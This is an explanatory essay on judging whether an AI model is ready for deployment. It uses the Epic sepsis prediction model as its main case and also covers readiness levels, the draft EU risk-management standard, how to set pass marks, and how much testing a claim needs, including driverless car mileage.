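# Assessing whether a trained AI model is ready for deployment

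## Why accuracy on a test set does not show that a model is ready

Assessing whether a trained AI model is ready for deployment means finding out, before anyone relies on it, whether it will do its job acceptably where people intend to use it. Developers and the organisations that buy the model share this work, and for some uses outside assessors and regulators also have a say. Between them, they measure how often the model errs, test it on altered or damaged inputs, connect it to the software it will run with, watch staff use it, and look for people it could harm. Accuracy on a test set is usually the first figure given, and sometimes the only one. It is useful, but it covers only part of what makes a model ready.

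### Training, testing and the assumption behind the score

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, such as an X-ray into a probability of pneumonia or a patient's record into a risk score. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters. To train the model, developers typically collect examples with known answers. They run the model on these examples, measure the error, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it, often repeating these steps millions of times.

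A model with enough parameters can bring its error on the training examples close to zero by memorising them, which does not help it with new cases. This is called overfitting. To detect it, developers set aside some of the data before training and score the finished model only on that part, called the test set or held-out data. If the model gets k of the n test cases right, its accuracy is k/n.

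The fraction k/n estimates the probability that the model will get the next case right, provided that case comes from the same source as the test cases and is selected and labeled in the same way. In statistical terms, the test cases and the next case must be independent draws from the same distribution, D. Cases in use come from another distribution, D′, which may reflect another hospital, a later year or a different scanner. This difference is called distribution shift, and k/n alone does not show how much it will reduce accuracy. Randomly splitting one dataset ensures that the test cases resemble the training cases, but the cases a model meets in deployment tend to differ from both.

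The obvious remedy is external validation, a test on cases from an institution that contributed nothing to the training data, but it is rare in at least one area of medicine. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 239 studies of AI for deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses electrodes implanted in the brain. Only 14 included external validation, and 26 had no formal validation of any kind. In 63, the model had more input features than training examples, which makes overfitting more likely.

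### Model and system, provider and deployer

A test-set score measures only the model, but patients are affected by the whole AI system, which also includes the data feeds, software, hardware and procedures through which people use the model. For a hospital risk score, the system includes the feed of laboratory results, the threshold above which a score triggers an alert, the screen where the alert appears and the nurse who has to decide what to do about it.

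Two organisations are usually responsible for the system. The provider develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name; the deployer uses it in its own work. A software company that sells a risk score is a provider, and the hospital that uses the score is a deployer. The provider has the training data, but the model must work on the deployer's patients.

Engineers also separate verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification suits the real need. In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) phrase these as two questions: "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?" (Medical researchers use "validation" more loosely, for any test of a model on patient data, as in "external validation".) A model can meet its specification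 very well and still be the wrong product, which is close to what happened with a widely used sepsis warning tool.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague, so hospitals want a warning. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model to predict sepsis. The model was a penalised logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of items from the patient's record. Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

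Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

In 2021 a team at Michigan Medicine that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published an external validation of the sepsis model. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, while raising alerts on 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Sepsis occurred in only 843 of the stays with alerts, about 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate eight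 patients to find one case. The model also added little to what clinicians were already doing, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all cases.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the wide gap to what Epic counted as a correct answer. Epic's developers treated a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, although billing practices vary. They also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health agencies apply, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had already intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but the two teams had measured different things, and he thought only the Michigan team's measure mattered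 to a hospital.

On this account, the model broadly met a poor specification. A bigger test set would not have exposed the problem, because ten times as many stays with the same billing labels and timing would probably have given the same misleadingly high AUROC, with a smaller margin of error. Epic disputed the study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*), and a company spokesperson said customers could tailor the model to their own practice (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

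The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later analysis of 77,000 adult inpatients that measures the timing problem. When the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs in the record that clinicians already suspected sepsis. An early warning is useful mainly before clinicians have that suspicion, so the figure a buyer needed was 53%.

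Conditions also changed after the model was deployed. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported receiving too many. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, which would be distribution shift. But even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward that has no staff to spare.

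Version 2, Epic's 2022 replacement for this model, combines many small decision trees, uses an international consensus definition of sepsis known as Sepsis-3, and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new model performed better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the site, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model running silently in the background. The new model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 on scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

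Most of the model's alerts are still false. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the site with the best AUROC, sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the encounters included in the evaluation, or about 18 in every 1,000. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the model flags 11 of those 18 and wrongly flags about 4% of the other 982, which adds 39 false alarms. Roughly one alert in five is correct. AUROC does not depend on how rare a condition is, but the share of correct alerts depends on it heavily, and nurses have to respond to those alerts. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases also ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so the model could perform very differently at a hospital that copied its threshold from another.

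A model's measured accuracy depends on how evaluators define the condition it predicts, as well as on where they test it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they applied. The distinction between provider and deployer is also less clear in this case, because Epic fixed the model's design and inputs but the hospital group trained it on about 250,000 of its own encounters.

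Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, got an even wider spread of results from one untuned model and a single set of 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They first evaluated the model once per stay, the usual method. For patients with sepsis they took its highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else its highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. They then evaluated the model hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and false alerts rose to 24 for every true one. When they simulated a common workflow setting that mutes further alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUROC dropped to 0.53.

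### Readiness in gated stages

Engineers outside AI have long treated readiness as a matter of degree. NASA grades space hardware by technology readiness level, with a review before each step up. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020) adapted the idea to machine learning, and Lavin and colleagues expanded it a year later into Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels, which run from 0 to 9. Levels 0 to 4 take an idea from mathematics to a demonstration on real data, and level 9 is deployment. A good score on representative test data is roughly what level 4 requires, and most of what a buyer would call readiness comes later, in levels 5 to 8.

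| Level | What changes | What the gate review examines | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, capability | The model passes from research to product development and becomes one module of a larger application | Completed research checks; draft product requirements | A working group from several disciplines, with stakeholders who must agree on the requirements |
| 6, application | Engineers rewrite the code to product standard and test the model against shifts in the data | Code quality, data pipelines, legal compliance, ethics | Researchers, engineers and product managers; team leads decide |
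| 7, integration | The model joins existing production systems | Data pipelines and test suites, including critical scenarios | Infrastructure, applied AI and quality assurance engineers |
| 8, flight-ready | The whole system works in its final form under expected conditions | Every technical and product requirement, one by one | A panel representing all stakeholders |

At each gate, the reviewers either pass the technology or give the team a list of tasks. Level 7 brings together two kinds of engineer because a model's unstated assumptions often appear during integration, where software engineers working alone could miss them. Level 8 adds trials close to live use, such as shadow and canary testing, and ends with a decision on whether to deploy. Lavin and Renard recommend that the panel ask what the worst case is and how the team has prepared for it. The framework specifies who reviews the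 earliest research (the head of the laboratory) and the final release. For the stages in between, it describes the working group and what is being reviewed in more detail than the reviewers.

A system's level is the lowest level among its parts. If the model is at level 8 and the data feed is at level 4, the system is at level 4. Each part works on what it receives from the others, so a mature model does not fix an immature feed. Version 2 of the sepsis model depends on blood counts in this way. Its scores in the first hour after arrival are unreliable without one, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour with no blood count available. A faster laboratory might help those patients, but better discrimination would not. The rule does not account for parts that are each ready but fail together. Lavin and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they describe a recycling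 app, where many difficulties arose from combining components that teams had developed and checked separately.

They support the framework with case histories from their own projects, which cannot show how the same teams would have done without it. The framework is still somewhat useful for measuring readiness. Souei and colleagues applied an adapted readiness scale to their 239 brain-stimulation studies and placed 66% of them at level 4 and none at level 7 or above. They attributed the low ratings more to limited validation than to weak algorithms.

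### What an assessment has to answer

The readiness levels specify what a team should examine, but each organisation sets its own passing figures. An assessor still has to determine how well the model performs on cases, labels and points in time that match its intended purpose. The assessor also has to establish under what changes that performance holds, given how much the sepsis results varied between hospitals. The system around the model matters too, since muting alerts was enough to remove most of the model's discrimination in the Boston data. The effects of using the model are harder to determine. The four-system study by Wong and colleagues, though large, was not designed to find out whether the alerts saved lives.

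Epic supplied the first figures for its own model, and hundreds of hospitals were running it by the time a customer's researchers published theirs. Singh concluded that clinical software needs more regulatory oversight. Outside judgement of this kind relies on standards, conformity assessment and certification. A standard is a published document of agreed requirements or methods, usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements, and either the provider or an outside body can carry it out. Certification is an independent body's written statement that the product, process or organisation meets them.

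## Setting the intended use and the pass marks before testing

Epic and the Michigan researchers got different results for the sepsis model largely because they had never agreed on what counted as a correct alert. A provider can avoid such disputes by writing down, before any testing, what the system is for, what could go wrong, how much risk is acceptable and which results would show that the risk is low enough. The timing matters because a team that has already seen its results can usually find a reason to accept them. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand.

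### The draft European standard

CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), usually called by its draft number, prEN 18228, sets out a procedure for these steps. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, wrote the draft at the European Commission's request to support the AI Act. The method comes from product safety. Managers set a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. Staff then analyse the risks, evaluate them against the criteria, test the system and add protective measures. They judge the remaining risk, first for each hazard and then for the whole system, and keep collecting information after release. They keep the records in a risk management file.

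The document is still a draft. Its working group finished the text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, opened on 7 May 2026, nearly fifteen months after the due date in iTeh Standards' online catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*. The entry gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. Germany's public consultation ran until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft's page on the website of DIN, the German standards institute.

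The draft could be published quickly if the members approve it. In an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) let drafts skip the usual formal vote after a positive enquiry, with comments held over for the next version. A negative result would not necessarily prevent publication. EN 18286, a companion standard on quality management, failed its enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, but Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed it as published by July. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that in October the Commission announced the standard's citation in the EU's Official Journal, which gives such a standard legal effect.

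### From intended purpose to hazards

The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions. CEN and CENELEC take this definition from the AI Act, which counts the provider's sales materials as evidence of that purpose, along with the instructions and technical documentation. A company that sells a sepsis alert as suitable for every patient therefore cannot excuse itself by saying it tested the alert only on adults.

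A usable statement also specifies the domain of use, the range of inputs and conditions within which the system is meant to work. For a sepsis alert, the statement might read: "prompts a nurse to check an adult on a general ward for sepsis before clinicians suspect it, once a blood count is available." Each phrase excludes something, and the last excludes many patients in their first hour at the hospital, when version 2 of Epic's model is unreliable.

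Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It can be innocent. A busy nurse may take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is well, although the provider meant alerts only as a prompt to check the patient. A manager may copy the alert threshold from another hospital. The other system may also be an AI, such as a program that reads the score and orders antibiotics on its own.

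The team uses the purpose and the misuse to identify hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and the situations that expose people to them. For example, a missed case of sepsis is a hazard. It becomes a hazardous situation when the patient is getting sicker on a ward where staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance. The harm is organ damage from late treatment. Separating the hazard, the situation and the harm is useful because the provider can act on each one. A better model misses fewer cases, an on-screen notice can discourage staff from relying on the absence of an alert, and routine checks limit the damage when they do.

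### Estimating the risk

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the draft text that iTeh Standards reproduces, the probability takes in how often people are exposed to the hazardous situation and whether they can avoid or limit the harm. For the missed sepsis case, that gives a chain:

P(harm) = P(missed case) × P(staff rely on the silence) × P(lasting harm from the delay)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier events have happened. At MetroHealth, where sepsis occurred in about 18 of every 1,000 encounters, a threshold that catches 60% of cases misses about 7. Suppose that staff rely on the absence of an alert in one missed case in ten, and that the delay causes lasting harm in one of five such cases. The probability of lasting harm is then 0.007 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00014, or one patient in about 7,000. The last two inputs are invented for illustration.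 A real provider would need ward observations and clinical studies to estimate them, and would probably remain much less sure of them than of the model's miss rate.

A team can rate severity in classes such as minor, serious and fatal instead of numbers, but it still has to add up the risks. Twenty unrelated hazards that each harm one patient in 7,000 would together harm about one in 350, which is why the draft has separate criteria for the overall residual risk.

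### Harm to fundamental rights

CEN and CENELEC started from a product-safety definition of harm, which covers injury and damage, and added interference with fundamental rights, such as privacy. Interference does not require any loss. For example, looking at someone's private data without consent interferes with their privacy, even if they never find out.

Rights are hard to fit into a calculation of probability and severity. The draft separates absolute rights, such as the prohibition of torture, which nobody may limit even in a declared emergency, from qualified rights, such as privacy, which allow interference under conditions set by law. A provider cannot reasonably declare some low rate of violations of an absolute right acceptable, or offset them with benefits to other people. For a qualified right, the provider has to ask whether an interference meets the legal conditions, which cannot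 be determined from a test set. The answer can also depend on the deployer, because some rights bind only the state while others, such as protection from discrimination, can bind private companies too. The same face-matching software might therefore need different criteria in a police station and in a shop.

The notes in the draft describe consulting affected people as useful when a provider defines its criteria, and the draft's definitions allow representatives, such as advocacy groups, to be consulted in their place. An annex covers criteria for interference with rights, but it is informative, which means it offers guidance and adds no requirements.

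### Four ways to decide what risk is acceptable

The draft defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". CEN and CENELEC require each provider to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but do not specify acceptable levels. The provider therefore needs a method for setting those levels, and the sepsis alert is a fair test of the main methods.

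One way to set a pass mark is to require that the system do no worse than a competent human. This makes sense where software takes over a person's task, as in driving. But a sepsis alert works alongside nurses and doctors, and one that caught exactly the patients they already catch would pass while adding only interruptions. The hospital would also have to measure how many cases its staff recognise without the alerts, and how early, and decide how experienced and rested the nurse used for comparison should be.

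Comparing a model with the system it would replace is easier, because the hospital can run both on the same patients. Version 2 of Epic's model passes this test because it outperformed the original in the four-system study. But the original was easy to outperform, and most of the new model's alerts are still false. A hospital that had no alerts before would have no earlier system to compare the model with.

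A fixed numerical target is harder to reinterpret once the results are in. But if a hospital had required an AUROC of at least 0.90, version 2 at Mass General Brigham would have passed under one definition of sepsis and failed under two others. Such a target still means little until the provider has also fixed the definition, the time window and whether to count by patient or by hour.

The remaining approach weighs benefit against harm. Suppose the hospital judges one missed case to be as bad as 20 false alarms, and counts each false alarm as one unit of harm. Per 1,000 encounters at MetroHealth, without alerts, 18 missed cases would amount to 18 × 20 = 360 units. With the alerts, 7 missed cases and 39 false alarms would amount to 7 × 20 + 39 = 179. The alerts look clearly worthwhile if staff would have missed every case without them. But if clinicians had already spotted 9 of the 11 patients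 the model caught, the alerts would catch only 2 more cases, preventing 40 units of harm while their false alarms added 39. The hospital would be about even, before counting the time spent on nine redundant alerts.

Weighing benefit against harm comes closest to what the hospital cares about, and the comparison with the old system is a sensible minimum to add. But weighing the two is unsuitable for absolute rights, and it requires somebody to decide how many interruptions a missed case is worth, since missed cases harm patients while false alarms mostly burden nurses.

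A provider that promises to reduce every risk as far as possible still has to decide when to stop, because another round of testing or a second reviewer will nearly always reduce the risk a little more. If it stops where further reduction would cost far more than it is worth, it is weighing costs against benefits and should explain its judgement.

### Turning a cost judgement into a decision threshold

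The same cost ratio determines when the system should raise an alert. Let p be the predicted probability that a patient has sepsis, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed case (a false negative), with a correct decision costing nothing. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is wrong whenever the patient does not have sepsis. Silence has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The alert is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

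p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the alert threshold is a probability of 1/21, or about 4.8%. For example, among 1,000 patients who each have a 5% probability of sepsis, alerting on everyone produces 950 false alarms, or 950 units of harm, while alerting on no one misses 50 cases, or 1,000 units. At a probability of 4%, alerting on everyone causes 960 units of harm and alerting on no one causes 800, so it is better not to alert.

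People are often surprised by how low the alert threshold is. The calculation also works in reverse, from a threshold to the weighting of harms it implies. A hospital that alerts at 10% risk is treating a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone there has discussed it.

The formula needs calibrated probabilities, which means that about 5 of every 100 patients given a 5% probability have sepsis. A raw risk score may not be calibrated, so the hospital has to check what share of patients at each score have sepsis. The formula also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. On a ward where nurses have started to ignore alerts, one more may do far more harm than the first.

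### Deriving the pass marks

The decision threshold applies to each patient, while a pass mark applies to the test results as a whole. The provider can derive the pass mark by starting with an acceptable level of risk and calculating how well the model must perform to meet it.

Suppose the provider accepts at most one case of lasting harm from missed alerts per 10,000 encounters. The earlier estimate of one in 7,000 exceeds this limit. With the same invented figures for staff behaviour and delay, the model may miss at most 0.0001 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.005 of all encounters, or 5 per 1,000. It must therefore catch at least 13 of the 18 cases per 1,000 encounters, so the pass mark is about 72%.

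Lowering the alert threshold would catch more cases but add to the 39 false alarms, so the hospital needs a second pass mark for workload, perhaps no more than 50 false alarms per 1,000 encounters. If no threshold meets both pass marks, the provider can improve the model, narrow the intended purpose or work on the rest of the system. If training and a clearer screen halved the share of missed cases in which staff rely on the absence of an alert, the model could miss up to 10 cases per 1,000, and the original 60% would be enough. But the provider would then depend on the training, and would need a pass mark for that as well.

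The full main pass mark might be "catches at least 72% of cases that meet the Sepsis-3 definition, among adults on general wards, counting only alerts raised before anyone orders a blood culture." The provider would normally add minimum results for groups such as older patients, since a good average can hide poor results for some groups. Robustness needs pass marks too, and a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers statistical methods for assessing it in neural networks. Developers of general-purpose models cannot list every use in advance, so many set thresholds for dangerous capabilities instead.

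### Whether providers should set their own pass marks

The provider therefore chooses the acceptable risk, the method of estimating it and the pass mark, even though it earns money when the system passes. The AI Act, the law behind the standard, gives the provider similar discretion. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, describes the Act's requirements as deliberately open-ended and notes that they make the provider responsible for judging the level of risk. For example, the Act requires that data have "appropriate statistical properties" without specifying them.

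The usual reply is that no single number fits every use. The draft covers providers of any size and AI systems as different as a sepsis alert and a tool that ranks job applicants. A 72% detection rate might be good for one system and unacceptable for another, and even the same sepsis model can pass or fail depending on how sepsis is defined. A universal pass mark would be either too low to have any effect or so high that it kept useful systems off the market.

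That is a good reason for leaving the numbers out of a general standard, but not for letting the provider choose them. A regulator or a medical society could set figures for sepsis alerts alone, and the draft leaves room for other standards or regulations to require specific methods for particular systems. A software company has no special authority on questions of values, such as what society will tolerate. Standards committees have a similar problem, because large companies can pay staff to take part while academics and civil society groups often struggle to find the time and money. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the European Commission for more openness about how AI standards are developed, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

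The draft does require providers to set objective criteria, take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art and keep records, so an assessor with access to the file can see what the provider decided and ask why. A hospital without that access can still ask for the pass marks, the reasoning behind them and the date the provider fixed them, or write its own pass marks into the purchase contract.

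## How much testing a performance claim needs

A pass mark such as "catches at least 72% of sepsis cases" is a claim about every patient the system will be used on, but a test covers only some of them. To support the claim, the provider has to choose a measure that matches it and test enough cases that a good result is unlikely to be luck. The amount of testing needed depends mostly on how rare the failures are, and can be a few hundred patients or billions of miles of driving.

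### Choosing what to measure

The main measures for a system that either raises an alarm or stays silent are sensitivity, specificity and precision. Sensitivity, which machine-learning engineers call recall, is the share of real cases that trigger an alarm. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who don't trigger one. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. As with the sepsis alerts, precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of people who have the condition. The table shows the results of applying a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity to 10,000 patients, 2% of whom have the condition.

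| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms are correct, a precision of about 27%. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 49 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them is enough to swamp the true alarms. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

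At a prevalence of 20%, the same model would have a precision of 82%. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients would measure a precision of 95%, which would badly mislead a hospital where 2% of patients are sick. Sensitivity and specificity vary less between places, though they can change if, for example, the new patients have milder disease.

Accuracy doesn't help much here, because the model is right 94.9% of the time and a program that never raised an alarm would be right 98% of the time. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends comparing models with trivial baselines like this, though not only with them.

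AESIA also advises providers to choose metrics to suit the intended purpose and the harms identified in the risk analysis. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the EU, gives hiring as an example. An employer worried about missing strong candidates would favour recall, while one that wants to filter out unqualified applicants would favour precision.

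If people act on the predicted probabilities themselves, the provider also has to check calibration, because good discrimination does not guarantee it. Halving every predicted probability keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC does not change, but many patients fall below the alert threshold. Conversely, a model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

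Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 patients whose predicted risk is about 5% and finds that 60 have sepsis. The model could still be perfectly calibrated, because chance alone would put the count for such a model between about 37 and 63 in 95% of tests.

### The margin of error

The same kind of chance variation affects every test score. If a model gets a share p of n independent cases right, the 95% confidence interval is approximately:

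p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 950 correct out of 1,000, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 93.6% to 96.4%. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated tests. Because the number of cases is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

For sensitivity, n is the number of sick patients only. A test on 1,000 patients at 2% prevalence includes about 20 sick patients. If the model catches 18, its measured sensitivity is 90%, and the formula gives a margin of 13 points, so the upper end is an impossible 103%. The formula uses an approximation that is inaccurate in small samples, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a warning against using it on fewer than a few hundred test cases. The Wilson interval, a better method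 for small samples, gives about 70% to 97%.

Testing the sepsis alert against its 72% pass mark therefore takes many cases. If the alert really catches 76% of cases, the margin of error must be no more than 4 points, which requires about 440 sepsis cases. At MetroHealth's rate of 18 per 1,000, the hospital would need about 24,000 encounters to find that many. Even then, the alert would fail the test about half the time, because its measured result would fall below 76%. For an 80% chance of passing, the hospital would need roughly 900 sepsis cases and 50,000 encounters. A test's chance of detecting a real difference is called its power. The International Network recommends a power analysis when evaluators assess a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, but lets them balance the number of questions against their budget. Its guidance builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards and measurement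 agency, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

The right interval also depends on which kind of accuracy the evaluator wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), presents a statistical model that separates two kinds. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work. The usual formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy, which is what a deployer normally needs.

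Running each question several times makes the estimate of generalized accuracy more precise, but cannot make up for too few questions. NIST's researchers narrowed the intervals further with a regression model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. They tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method requires more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

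### Rare failures and the rule of three

Some failures are so serious that a provider hopes to see none in testing. A clean record still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is f, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on f is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a provider needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the provider needs about 47,000 trials.

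*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure the rate to within 20%, and to show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers.

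| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles, counting deaths | Miles, counting reported injuries | Miles, counting reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

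The last row comes from this formula, where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the rate expected for the cars:

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the difference between the rates is squared, small improvements are very hard to prove. Showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also warned that the human death rate might keep falling, which would lower the rate the cars have to beat. But the human rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

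Counting less severe events reduces the amount of testing needed, as the columns for injuries and crashes show, and a large improvement reduces it further. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts a comparison over just 7.1 million miles in which Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury than human drivers. Insurance claims are also frequent events. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles.

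Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports that the company had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets, and 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death, against 0.21. There is less evidence for individual cities. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. By the rule of three, its true rate could be as high as 3/8.6, or 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. It also had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, where it had driven 67 million miles. The same calculation there gives an upper limit of 0.045, against a human rate of 0.15, which is good evidence that Waymo has fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in that city.

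Minor crashes are an imperfect guide to fatal ones, because a car can be better at avoiding some kinds of crash than others. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The comparison also depends on an adjustment for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo drove most of these miles in paid service, so they could not have informed the original decision to release the cars.

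Simulation can provide evidence earlier, because engineers do not have to wait for rare situations. Suppose road records show another car running a red light across the vehicle's path once every million miles. To keep deaths from this cause below one per 100 million miles, the vehicle must avoid a fatal crash in at least 99 of 100 such encounters. By the rule of three, 300 simulated encounters without a fatal crash would show that. Gathering the same evidence on the road would take 300 million miles. The simulated result depends on the simulator's accuracy and covers only the situations that engineers thought to include. Waymo (2023) combined its road data with reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of collision avoidance. Kalra and Paddock recommended methods like these but expected some uncertainty to remain.

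Their calculation assumes nothing is known about the car's safety before its first mile. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher on a system-safety mailing list objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that already justify some confidence, and that test miles should add to that confidence. The objection is fair, and counting the earlier evidence can reduce the number of miles needed, but only if that evidence is sound. The researcher also complains that people still claim great safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

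### What breaks the calculation

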